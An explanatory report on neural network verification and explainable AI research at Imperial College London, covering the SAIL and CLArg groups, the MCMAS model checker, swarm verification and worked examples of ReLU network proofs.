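# Neural network verification and explainable AI at Imperial College London

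## The two research groups and the ideas they start from

Neural network verification uses a computer to prove that a neural network behaves as it should on every input in a stated set. Explainable AI is the study of methods that give people the reasons for an AI system's output. Two groups in the Department of Computing at Imperial College London work on these problems using tools from formal logic. Alessio Lomuscio leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), which works mainly on verification. Francesca Toni leads the Computational Logic and Argumentation group (CLArg), which builds explanations from arguments for and against a decision. She also founded Imperial's Centre for Explainable AI.

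### The Safe AI Lab

Lomuscio came to neural networks from logic. His 1999 PhD was in epistemic logic, a family of logics with operators for what each agent in a system knows. According to the research outline on his website, he worked in the 2000s on model checking, which automatically checks a logical formula against every state that a model of a system can reach. The lab's model checker, MCMAS, is part of this work. From 2010 to 2017 he worked on making model checking scale, including to robot swarms. The outline dates his work on neural networks from 2015. From 2020 to 2024 he focused on scalability and richer perception models, and since 2025 he has focused on multimodal models and agents, including vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into a robot's movements.

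The lab used to be called the Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS) group. SAIL (2018) announced a grant under the heading "SAIL (formerly VAS)", but Silverman uses the old name in *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with*, an undated Imperial feature about work under the same grant. The exact date of the change is therefore unclear.

That grant came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and ran from 2018 to 2022. SAIL's *Assured Autonomy* page describes two strands of work, one analysing neural networks in isolation and the other analysing several learned components as they interact with an environment. The project produced Venus, which is one of the lab's two main network verifiers, along with VeriNet. Also in 2018, the Royal Academy of Engineering gave Lomuscio a Chair in Emerging Technologies for five years, with the possibility of five more,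 according to SAIL's *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship* (2018). Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies* reports funding of £1.3m over ten years. Lomuscio said then that he would begin with "simple neural systems" and move on to large and recurrent networks.

In 2021 he launched a company, Safe Intelligence, to sell verification software. Silverman reports in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI* that the company later raised £4.15m in seed funding. The software's intended uses include lending models and the control of autonomous cargo aircraft. The lab now has a wider remit than its old name suggested. SAIL says its purpose is to make AI systems safe to deploy by finding their vulnerabilities, proving guarantees about them, training them to be robust and monitoring them in use. It counts conversational assistants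 and agents that run business workflows among the applications.

### The argumentation group and the Centre for Explainable AI

Toni formed CLArg in 2010. According to CLArg, computational argumentation emerged in the early 1990s as a framework that covered many existing formalisms for non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. The group also works on explainable AI and on argument mining, which means detecting arguments in text automatically.

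"Argument" here has close to its everyday meaning. In Silverman's feature, Toni gives the example of two people deciding whether to see a film. One has read bad reviews, and the other has a friend who liked it. A machine that argues combines such assertions with rules (if my friend liked it, I should go) to reach a conclusion. Two of her doctoral students at the time, Antonio Rago and Oana Cocarascu, were building a film recommender that worked this way. A film's director might be an argument for recommending it, and its genre an argument against. A user who asked why the film was recommended could see both arguments. If she replied that directors do not matter to her, the system would give every director less weight in her recommendations.

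Toni's two large grants were mainly for work on that exchange. The first was a research chair that the Royal Academy of Engineering and the bank J.P. Morgan funded from October 2020 to September 2025. Its goal was explanatory dialogue in both directions, which Idle, in *DoC researcher funded to collaborate with industry on world-leading AI research*, contrasts with existing work in which the machine explains and the human only listens. The second, ADIX (Argumentation-based Deep Interactive eXplanations), was a European Research Council grant of €2.5m (Brogan, *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*). It ran from October 2021 to September 2026 and applied the same idea to a range of data-driven methods, intended for medicine and law. Both end dates, given in Imperial College London's *Current and past projects*, have now passed.

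CLArg is the research group, and the chair and ADIX were grants to its leader. The Centre for Explainable AI is broader than any of them. It covers human-computer interaction and psychology as well as computing, and Imperial College London's *People* page for the Centre lists more than twenty members, including a surgeon, a specialist in antimicrobial resistance and a professor of consumer demand modelling. All the projects that Imperial lists for the Centre are grants to individual members, which suggests that it is more a network of researchers who bring their own funding than an institute with a budget.

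The Centre probably started in about 2020 or 2021. Its own pages give no founding date, but Imperial's description of its remit refers to a 2020 consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, and the earliest entries in Imperial's *News and events* are from 2021. Toni's home page of May 2024 names her as its founding leader. The Centre is still active. It runs a seminar series with CLArg that goes back to 2019, and Imperial's *Explainable AI Seminars @ Imperial* lists a talk on 25 September 2026 and another due on 22 October.

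The two groups share some people. Lomuscio and Toni have both held leadership posts in a doctoral training centre that Imperial runs with King's College London. Francesco Leofante wrote papers on network verification and repair with Lomuscio, then took up an Imperial fellowship on robust explanations. He is a member of Toni's Centre and became an assistant professor in the department in September 2025, according to his own group, Real Lab.

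### A loan classifier, and what a proof about it would be

Take a lender that decides on applications from two numbers, the applicant's income $x_1$ and existing debt $x_2$, both in units of £100,000. Suppose that training has produced this very small neural network (the numbers are invented):

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.2$$

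ReLU returns its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. The lender approves the loan if the score $s$ is above zero. For someone who earns £60,000 and owes £50,000, $h_1 = 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.7$ and $h_2 = 0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, so $s = 0.1$ and the lender approves the loan.

Larger networks of this type work the same way, with many more units and layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights, which can run to millions, and nobody can read a rule off them. With ReLU, the network computes one linear formula for each pattern of units that are on (positive) or off (zero). Two units allow at most four patterns, while $n$ units allow up to $2^n$, and much of the difficulty of verification comes from that number.

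If both figures move by £6,000, to an income of £54,000 and a debt of £56,000, the score becomes $0.52 - 0.34 - 0.2 = -0.02$ and the lender refuses. An adversarial example is an input like this, which somebody has altered slightly, in a way that ought not to matter but that changes the model's decision. Whether a change ought to matter can be hard to judge. A lender may well hold that a £6,000 change in each figure should count, and any classifier that refuses some applicants has applicants close to its boundary. The judgement is easier for images, where a small change in lighting should not stop a model from recognising a runway.

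A specification settles the matter by stating exactly what has to hold. The most common one in this field is local robustness, the property that the decision stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x$. For the approved applicant it reads:

$$s(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_1 - x_1| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } |x'_2 - x_2| \le \varepsilon$$

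Specifications can also cover all inputs, such as "a rise in income never turns an approval into a refusal". This network satisfies that specification because any approved applicant has a positive $h_1$, and each extra unit of income then adds 2 to $h_1$ and lowers the output by at most 1 through $h_2$.

Formal verification means proving by computation that a system meets its specification for every input or run in a given set, whereas a test runs the system on only some of the inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.06$, the applicants whom the network refuses make up about 1.4% of the square around the original one, so fifty random tests would miss all of them about half the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, the network refuses no one in the square, but even a million tests could not establish this with certainty. A one-line proof establishes it for all of the infinitely many applicants in the square.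 Both units are on everywhere in it, so the score simplifies to $x_1 - x_2$, and its lowest value is $0.56 - 0.54 = 0.02$.

In their survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues conclude that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that autonomous robots behave correctly. Lomuscio's case for verification starts from the same point, though his account of what proofs deliver has become more modest. In Silverman's feature, he hoped for complete confidence that safety-critical systems would behave correctly "in all scenarios". In its summary of a later talk he gave, I-X, Imperial's AI initiative, promises guarantees in the neighbourhood of selected inputs. The loan example supports the second claim, because the proof holds for one applicant and those close to her, and the lender would need another proof for the next applicant.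 The proof also holds only for the property in the specification, so a network can be robust around every applicant on file and still discriminate unfairly between them.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. A crude verifier might bound each unit separately and then combine the bounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.04$, this gives a lower bound of 0.58 on $h_1$ and an upper bound of 0.44 on $h_2$, so the score is at least $0.58 - 0.44 - 0.2 = -0.06$. This bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out refusal, because a score of −0.06 would mean refusal. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest income in the range (for $h_1$) with the highest (for $h_2$), and no applicant has both. The verifier is sound because its bound is never above the true minimum, but it is incomplete because it cannot settle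 this property, even though the property is true.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If the verifier divides the income range into eight slices of £1,000 each, the same arithmetic gives a score of at least 0.01 in every slice, which proves the property. This takes eight calculations instead of one. On a large network, the number of cases can grow so fast that checking them all would take impractically long, so researchers use both complete verifiers and sound-but-incomplete ones.

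### Faithful and plausible explanations

The applicant with £54,000 of income and £56,000 of debt wants to know why the lender refused her. An explanation here means the reasons for a model's output, given to a person. It is faithful if those reasons actually produced the output. "Your debt is larger than your income" is faithful because, for her, the score equals income minus debt. "Your employment history is too short" would be plausible, since lenders do care about employment history, but it would not be faithful, because employment history is not an input to the network.

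The explanation would not be faithful for everyone. An applicant with an income of £15,000 and a debt of £12,000 scores $0.18 - 0 - 0.2 = -0.02$ and is also refused, although his income exceeds his debt. At his income, $h_2$ is off, so a different linear formula applies. An explanation can therefore be accurate for one decision but wrong about the model as a whole, and a reader cannot tell this from the wording without checking the model. If the letter adds that £3,000 more income would have brought an approval, anyone with access to the network can confirm this by running it at £57,000. A statement that describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision is called a counterfactual explanation.

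Even a faithful explanation may be impossible to give in practice. Seth Flaxman, then a statistician at Imperial, described to Silverman a lending method that looks up the nine past customers most similar to the applicant and follows the majority. The method is easy to understand, but fully explaining a decision would require the records of nine other people, which the lender may not disclose and has often deleted.

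In the ADIX objectives published on CORDIS, the EU's research database, Toni complains that the field mostly produces "shallow, static explanations" with little about how the output came about. A graph of arguments shows the reasons for a decision if the graph computes that decision, as in the film recommender. If researchers instead draw up the graph afterwards to describe a neural network that reached its decision some other way, they still have to demonstrate that the graph is faithful to the network.

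### From small models to frontier models

Both traditions developed around logical systems and small models. The main question for the rest of this report is what they can contribute to work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Verification is hard to scale to these models because the number of on-off patterns is already hard to manage in far smaller networks. Specifying what to verify may be even harder. A lender can write down how many pounds' difference should not affect a loan decision, but it is much less clear which rewordings of a request should leave a chatbot's answer unchanged, or what formula would express that the answer is honest.

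Explanation faces a different problem. A language model readily gives reasons for its answer, and they are usually plausible, but it is hard to establish whether they influenced the answer. One proposal from Toni's group, the argumentative large language model, has the language model write and score the arguments, then uses a fixed rule that anyone can recompute to determine the decision. This makes the last step faithful, but the scores still come from the language model.

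## Checking what agents know and can do: the MCMAS model checker

Unlike the loan classifier, which makes a single decision, the systems in much of Lomuscio's earlier work keep running, with several agents acting at once and each seeing only part of what is going on. Whether such a system is correct often depends on what its agents know. For example, each party should know who the other is after an authentication protocol, and only the payer should know who paid after an anonymous payment. MCMAS is a model checker for such requirements. It takes a description of the agents and a logical formula about time, knowledge or strategy, and determines whether the formula is true of the system.

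MCMAS has been open source since 2003. Lomuscio and Raimondi described an early version in *MCMAS* while they were at University College London. The fullest account is a later paper with the same short title (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015), which covers version 1.2.2. SAIL now offers version 1.3.0.

### Interpreted systems

MCMAS represents agents as an interpreted system, a model that Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi popularised in the 1990s for reasoning about knowledge. Each agent $i$ has four components:

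- a finite set $L_i$ of local states, each of which holds the information the agent has at one moment, but not necessarily everything it observed earlier
- a finite set $Act_i$ of actions
- a protocol $P_i$, which gives the actions the agent may take in each local state
- an evolution function $\tau_i$, which gives its next local state from its current one and the actions of all the agents

Agent 0 is the environment. The model also needs a set of initial states and a list of which basic facts hold in which states. A global state is a tuple $(l_0, l_1, \dots, l_n)$ with one local state per agent. An agent sees only its own entry, so it cannot tell two global states apart if that entry is the same in both:

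$$s \sim_i s' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad l_i(s) = l_i(s')$$

Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate this with the bit-transmission problem. A sender has to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. The sender keeps sending the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver does nothing until it has the bit, and from then on it sends acknowledgements.

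The sender's local state consists of its bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived, which makes four possibilities. The receiver has three: it holds nothing, a 0 or a 1. The channel is the environment, and at each step it lets through both messages, either one of them, or neither. Sender and receiver could in principle be in twelve combinations of states, but the system can reach only six:

| State | Sender's bit | Acknowledgement arrived | Receiver holds |
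|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 0 | no | nothing |
| B0 | 0 | no | 0 |
| C0 | 0 | yes | 0 |
| A1 | 1 | no | nothing |
| B1 | 1 | no | 1 |
| C1 | 1 | yes | 1 |

The system starts in A0 or A1. It moves from A to B when the channel delivers the bit, and from B to C when the channel delivers an acknowledgement. (If one also counts the channel's own four local states, 18 of 48 global states are reachable, but this changes nothing below.)

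### Formulas about time, knowledge and strategy

The specification language, ATLK, combines alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which is about what groups of agents can bring about, with operators for knowledge. Its main operators have these truth conditions at a state $s$:

- $AG\,\varphi$ ("on all paths, always") is true if $\varphi$ holds in every state of every path that starts at $s$. A path is an infinite run in which each step follows the protocols and evolution functions.
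- $K_i\,\varphi$ ("agent $i$ knows") is true if $\varphi$ holds in every reachable state $s'$ with $s \sim_i s'$.
- $C_\Gamma\,\varphi$ ("it is common knowledge in group $\Gamma$") is true if $\varphi$ holds in every state that a chain of links connects to $s$, where each link joins two states that some member of $\Gamma$ cannot tell apart.
- $\langle\!\langle \Gamma \rangle\!\rangle G\,\varphi$ ("group $\Gamma$ can enforce $\varphi$ forever") is true if the members of $\Gamma$ have strategies that keep $\varphi$ true whatever the other agents do. A similar operator, $\langle\!\langle \Gamma \rangle\!\rangle F\,\varphi$, is for making $\varphi$ true eventually.

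In this sense, an agent knows whatever holds in all the situations compatible with its local state. The person who builds the model works out what those situations are, so the agent doesn't have to think and could be a thermostat.

In the bit-transmission problem, the sender and receiver together cannot enforce delivery, because the channel may drop every message. A designer who considers this assumption too pessimistic can add a fairness condition, such as "the channel works in both directions infinitely often". MCMAS then excludes the runs that violate the condition, and in all the remaining runs the bit eventually arrives.

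The strategic operators need some care when agents cannot see everything. Suppose an agent faces a closed safe that opens with either button 0 or button 1, depending on a code the agent cannot see. By default, MCMAS lets a strategy pick different actions in states that look the same to the agent, so it would report that the agent can open the safe, even though the agent would have to guess the right button. Lomuscio and colleagues provide an option that restricts MCMAS to uniform strategies, in which an agent always does the same thing in the same local state. No single button works for both codes, so under this option MCMAS would report that the agent cannot guarantee opening the safe.

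### How MCMAS computes the answer

A system with billions of states is too large to list, so MCMAS stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). It numbers the states in binary, so eight states need three Boolean variables, and the number of variables grows with the logarithm of the number of states. A set of states then becomes a Boolean function that is true only for its members. For example, $\neg x_1 \vee (x_1 \wedge \neg x_2 \wedge \neg x_3)$ describes five of the eight states. As a full decision tree over $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, this function has 15 nodes. Merging identical branches and removing tests that don't affect the result leaves 5. On large, regular sets the reduction can be many orders of magnitude. A program can also compute unions, intersections and complements directly on the diagrams.

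MCMAS next finds the reachable states by starting from the initial states, adding every state that one step can lead to, and repeating until no new states appear. It then computes the set of states where each part of the formula is true, starting with the innermost parts and working outward.

Take the claim that whenever the sender has an acknowledgement and its bit is 0, the sender knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0:

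$$AG\big((\mathit{recack} \wedge \mathit{bit0}) \rightarrow K_S K_R\, \mathit{bit0}\big)$$

1. The formula $\mathit{bit0}$ is true in A0, B0 and C0.
2. For $K_R\,\mathit{bit0}$, the program takes the states where $\mathit{bit0}$ is false (A1, B1 and C1) and adds every state that the receiver cannot tell apart from one of them. This adds A0, since the receiver holds nothing in both A0 and A1. The receiver therefore knows the bit is 0 in the two states left over, B0 and C0.
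3. For $K_S K_R\,\mathit{bit0}$, the program starts from the states where $K_R\,\mathit{bit0}$ is false (A0, A1, B1 and C1) and adds those that the sender cannot tell apart from them. This adds B0, because a sender without an acknowledgement cannot tell whether its bit got through. Only C0 is left.
4. C0 is also the only state where the sender has an acknowledgement and its bit is 0. The implication is therefore true in all six states, and the $AG$ formula is true.

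In B0 the receiver already knows the bit, but the sender still considers A0 possible. An acknowledgement rules A0 out, because a receiver that holds nothing never sends one. This depends on how the channel is modelled. If the channel could forge acknowledgements, the sender could have one while the receiver holds nothing, and the formula would be false. MCMAS checks only the description it is given, so whoever writes that description has to make sure it fits the real system.

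A stronger formula, with common knowledge between sender and receiver in place of the sender's knowledge, is false. In C0 the receiver cannot rule out B0, because it does not know whether its acknowledgement arrived. In B0 the sender cannot rule out A0, and in A0 the receiver cannot rule out A1, where the bit is 1. Three links therefore lead from C0 to a state where $\mathit{bit0}$ is false. This agrees with the well-known result in epistemic logic that agents cannot gain common knowledge over an unreliable channel.

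The temporal and strategic operators need repeated passes that update a set of states until it reaches a fixed point, where another pass would leave it unchanged. To evaluate $AG\,\varphi$, a model checker can start from the states where $\varphi$ is false and keep adding states that can reach the set in one step. When the set stops growing, $AG\,\varphi$ is true in all the states outside it. For $\langle\!\langle \Gamma \rangle\!\rangle G\,\varphi$, MCMAS starts from the states where $\varphi$ is true and discards those in which the group has no joint action guaranteed to keep the system in the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to discard.

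MCMAS can also show why a formula is true or false. If an agent does not know $\varphi$, the counterexample is a state where $\varphi$ is false and which the agent cannot distinguish from the current one. If a group can enforce an outcome, the witness contains the actions that do so, which give the user a strategy. Lomuscio and colleagues demonstrate this on the story of Tian Ji, a general who races three horses against a king's three. The king's horse is faster in each speed class, but the general knows that the king will run his horses from fastest to slowest. The general wins by losing the first race with his slowest horse, then beating the king's middle horse with his fastest and the king's slowest with his middle one.

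### Measured performance

Lomuscio and colleagues compared MCMAS with other tools on the dining cryptographers, a standard anonymity problem. Some cryptographers have eaten together, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to find out which, without revealing who paid if it was one of them. Each tosses a coin, shows it to the neighbour on his right and announces whether the two coins he can see are the same or different. If he paid, he announces the opposite of what he sees. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid. The specification was that a cryptographer who did not pay learns either that nobody at the table paid or that one of the others did, but not which one.

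The other tools were MCTK and MCK, which was the first model checker for time and knowledge according to *Logic Column 19* (2007), a survey of the field. The times are in seconds, with a limit of 24 hours:

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCTK | MCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 75 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 35 | 47,937 |
| 50 | 13 | 72 | timeout |
| 60 | 14 | timeout | timeout |

The developers of MCMAS ran this comparison themselves on only one problem. They also tested MCMAS against NuSMV, a widely used model checker without knowledge operators, on a purely temporal formula about the same problem. NuSMV was faster with 100 cryptographers (118 seconds against 186), but it timed out with 250, which MCMAS finished in 51 minutes. The developers conclude only that the two perform broadly alike.

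The number of agents doesn't reliably predict how hard a problem is. In a puzzle about children who work out whether their own foreheads are muddy, MCMAS handled 120 children in 13 to 17 minutes. In a puzzle about prisoners who communicate through a single light switch, it took at least 100 minutes for 25 prisoners. The order in which a BDD tests the variables can affect the running time just as much. MCMAS solved a version of Tian Ji's race with 40 horses in under four minutes with one ordering and timed out with another.

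These tables give the number of BDD variables, not states, but the paper reports state counts for some applications. The model of a software procurement contract between several companies had about $10^6$ reachable states, and MCMAS checked formulas about it in a few seconds. One such formula was that a client who keeps to the contract knows that either the system is correctly installed or some penalty will apply. MCMAS also handled models of other business processes with up to $10^{12}$ states without difficulty.

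### State explosion and swarms of any size

The number of global states grows exponentially with the number of agents, a problem known as state explosion. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) measured this growth for robots that move along parallel tracks. Two robots had 201 reachable states, 30 had about $10^{27}$ and 60 had about $3.6 \times 10^{57}$, so each extra robot multiplied the number by roughly ten. MCMAS still checked the 30 robots in 18 seconds and the 60 in under 15 minutes, which shows how well BDDs compress regular systems. With 90 robots, it could not build the model within an hour.

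BDDs therefore delay state explosion without removing it. *MCMAS-SLK* (2014) presents a variant of MCMAS for strategy logic, which can express that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium (no player gains by changing only their own strategy). It reports that the size of the BDDs was the main obstacle to better performance.

A designer may also not know how many robots there will be. A faster checker would not solve this, because checking 60 robots does not prove anything about 61. Parameterised verification aims to prove a formula for every number of agents at once. One way is to find a cutoff, a number $c$ such that the answer for $c$ agents is also the answer for every larger number.

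Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that for one class of systems the cutoff is the number of agents that the formula mentions. In these systems, the agents are identical copies of a template, and each action is performed either by one agent alone or by all of them together. For example, if the formula mentions two robots in a system of 60, the record of those two in any run is also a possible run of a two-robot system, with pauses while the others act. Conversely, any run of two robots extends to 60 if the other 58 copy whatever the first robot does. The two systems therefore satisfy the same formulas about two robots as long as the formulas cannot count steps, so the logic leaves out the operator for "at the next step".

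In their example, each robot has a sensor that may be off by one position, and it halts when the sensor reads 3 or more. The formula to check is that a halted robot knows that every other robot is in the goal region, positions 2 to 4. Because the formula refers to only two robots, checking it on a system of two settles whether it holds for any number of robots. That check took less than a tenth of a second. The same method shows that a halted robot does not always know that the others have halted too.

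Robots in a real swarm also react individually to their surroundings, which this class of systems does not allow. In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) handled such swarms by abstraction, which replaces a system with a simpler one that has all of its behaviours and possibly more. They kept the robots that the formula mentions and merged the rest into one abstract agent. This agent records which local states contain at least one robot, but not how many robots each contains. When a robot leaves a local state, the abstract system therefore includes both the case where the state becomes empty and the case where other robots remain in it.

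A formula that is true of the abstract system is true of swarms of every size. If the formula is false there, it may still be true of every real swarm, because the abstract system can include behaviours that no real swarm has. In that case MCMAS-P, a version of MCMAS, searches for a cutoff by adding robots one at a time until the concrete system can match everything the abstract one does. The search may never end, since some swarms have no cutoff.

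Kouvaros and Lomuscio used MCMAS-P to check the alpha algorithm, a set of rules meant to keep a swarm of robots together. A robot that loses contact with the others turns round, and one that regains contact turns 90 degrees in a random direction. The specification was that every robot knows it will be in contact infinitely often. Dixon and colleagues had already found that this fails for three robots, but their result did not rule out that it holds for larger swarms. MCMAS-P found a cutoff of three in about nine minutes, then checked the three-robot system in 15 seconds. The specification fails there, so it fails for every swarm of more than two robots. In the counterexample, two robots set off east together and one sets off west. The lone robot loses contact, turns round and follows the others at the same speed, so it never catches up.

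That is a useful result about an algorithm roboticists had proposed, but the model was only a 5 × 5 grid whose edges wrap round, and it did not include collision avoidance. Kouvaros and Lomuscio say that their conditions cover only a small fraction of possible swarms. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

Later papers extend the approach to more kinds of system. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) covers agents with different roles and gives cutoff procedures for three classes of interaction. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues) covers systems that agents can join and leave while the system runs. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano) gives a procedure for swarms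 whose members act at random, though it settles only some cases. All of this work assumes that someone can write down each agent's protocol as rules over a finite set of states, which is not possible in the same way when a neural network chooses the actions.

### Why memory makes strategies undecidable

The agent at the safe fails because it has no memory. If it could remember its earlier attempts, it would press 0 and then 1, and the safe would open whatever the code was. An agent has perfect recall if its choice may depend on everything it has observed so far. Perfect recall is a natural assumption for a capable agent, but combined with imperfect information it makes ATL model checking undecidable, even for a small, finite system.

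The inventors of ATL announced this result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved it formally in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. They show how to turn any Turing machine (an idealised computer with an unlimited tape) into a game with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 form a team that has to keep the system out of an error state, and agent 3 decides how the game branches. The possible histories of a given length, placed side by side, represent the contents of the machine's tape, with one history for each cell and others separating the cells.

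Each history looks the same as one neighbour to agent 1 and as the other neighbour to agent 2. An agent must act identically after histories it cannot tell apart, so the correct action at one cell forces a matching action next to it. This carries the machine's state from cell to cell as its head moves. Any departure from the machine's rules leads to the error state, so the team can avoid the error forever exactly when the machine never halts. Turing proved that no program can decide whether any given machine halts, so no program can always decide whether the team can avoid the error.

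The simplest way to restore decidability is to remove the agents' memory, as MCMAS does. If an agent's choices depend only on its current local state, it has finitely many strategies, and a program can in principle try them all. A modeller can still give an agent limited memory by storing information in its local state, such as the last button pressed, but this adds states to the model.

Another way to make the problem decidable is to restrict what each agent observes. *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) proves that the problem is decidable with perfect recall if the agents' observations form a hierarchy, in which each agent sees everything that the agent below it sees. The Turing machine construction breaks this condition because agents 1 and 2 each observe something that the other cannot. A chain of command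 meets the condition if every superior sees everything that their subordinates see, but two robots with separate cameras generally do not.

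## Proving that a neural network meets a specification

A neural network's inputs are real numbers, so a model checker has no finite set of states to search. But a ReLU network has finitely many on-off patterns, each with its own linear formula, so a verifier can reduce a claim about infinitely many inputs to a finite number of linear problems. Much of the research, at Imperial and elsewhere, looks for ways to solve only a few of them.

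The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each take any value from −1 to 1:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \quad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2), \quad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The specification is that $y$ is at most 2.5 for all these inputs.

### An exact encoding of one ReLU

A verifier usually searches for a counterexample, here an input with $y > 2.5$. If there is none, the property is true. Everything in this search is linear except the ReLUs. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, handle a ReLU with input $z$ and output $h$ by adding a binary variable $\delta$, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If $z$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the encoding is:

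$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,\delta, \qquad h \le z - l(1 - \delta), \qquad \delta \in \{0, 1\}$$

With $\delta = 1$, the fourth constraint becomes $h \le z$, which with the second gives $h = z$. With $\delta = 0$, the third becomes $h \le 0$, so $h = 0$. For $h_1$ in the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the last two constraints are $h_1 \le 2\delta_1$ and $h_1 \le z_1 + 2(1 - \delta_1)$. A unit whose input never changes sign over the allowed inputs is stable. It needs no binary variable, since the same equation, either $h = z$ or $h = 0$, holds for all of those inputs.

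The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi can search it for a solution. The encoding is exact only if $l$ and $u$ bound $z$, because bounds that are too narrow would exclude some real inputs, which might include a counterexample. NSVerify, an earlier verifier from Lomuscio's lab, used one constant in place of the separate bounds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that NSVerify was sound and complete only if that constant was large enough.

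### Why the exact problem is NP-complete

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, as *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) notes. Part of this claim is that a counterexample can be confirmed in polynomial time. Once it is known which ReLUs are on and which are off for that counterexample, only a linear program is left, which can be solved in polynomial time.

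The other half is that the problem is as hard as any in NP, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find true-or-false values for some variables that make every clause in a list true. Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The clause "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$" becomes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$$

which is 0 if $a$ and $c$ are false and $b$ is true, and 1 for every other combination of true and false. To discourage values in between, subtract a penalty $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive elsewhere. With $m$ clauses, the total can reach $m$ only if some assignment makes all of them true. A fast verifier for the property "the output stays below $m$" would therefore be a fast solver for satisfiability, and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every such puzzle. One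 hidden layer is enough for this construction.

NP-completeness describes only the worst case, and the networks that people train may be easier to verify. Verifiers exploit this by using bounds that are quick to compute wherever they can.

### Interval bounds, the triangle relaxation and symbolic intervals

The method that needs the least computation bounds each unit separately, as in the loan example. Here, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie between −2 and 2, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This does not prove the property. The bound is loose because $h_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2 = 1$, and $h_2$ only when $x_2 = -1$.

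A tighter bound comes from the exact encoding if $\delta$ may take any value between 0 and 1. The two upper limits on $h$ then meet at $\delta = (z - l)/(u - l)$, which gives

$$h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

This is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together with $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$, it encloses a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph. In the example, the triangle relaxation gives $h_1 \le z_1/2 + 1$ and $h_2 \le z_2/2 + 1$. Adding these gives $y \le x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. This bound accounts for the opposite effects of $x_2$ on the two units, but it still doesn't prove that the network meets the specification.

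On a large network, a linear program with constraints for every unit can be slow to solve. Symbolic interval propagation avoids this by carrying linear formulas in the inputs from layer to layer. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2020) uses a version that replaces each unstable ReLU with the line $uz/(u - l)$. This line is parallel to the top of the triangle and lies $-ul/(u - l)$ below it. The verifier stores that distance as the unit's error. For both units in the example, the line is $z/2$ and the error is 1. The output is therefore between $x_1$ and $x_1 + 2$, and the upper bound is again 3. The stored errors also show how much each unit loosens the bounds, which is useful for the next step.

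### Branch and bound

When the bounds do not settle the question, the verifier splits it into cases. Suppose it first splits on $h_1$:

- If $h_1$ is off, then $y = h_2 \le z_2/2 + 1 \le 2$. The property is true here, and the verifier is done with this case.
- If $h_1$ is on, then $y \le z_1 + z_2/2 + 1$, which can be as high as 3. The verifier has to split this case again, on $h_2$.
  - If $h_2$ is on, $y = z_1 + z_2 = 2x_1 \le 2$.
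  - If $h_2$ is off, $y = z_1 \le 2$.

All the cases give a bound of 2, which is the true maximum, since the network outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. The proof needed three final cases instead of one for each of the four on-off patterns. On larger networks, good bounds can close a branch before the verifier has split on most of the network's units.

Most modern verifiers use this method, called branch and bound, according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026). A verifier can also split the range of an input, as in the loan example. This works well with five inputs but poorly with the thousands in an image. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) introduced a strategy for splitting on ReLUs that handled image networks where earlier methods had often failed.

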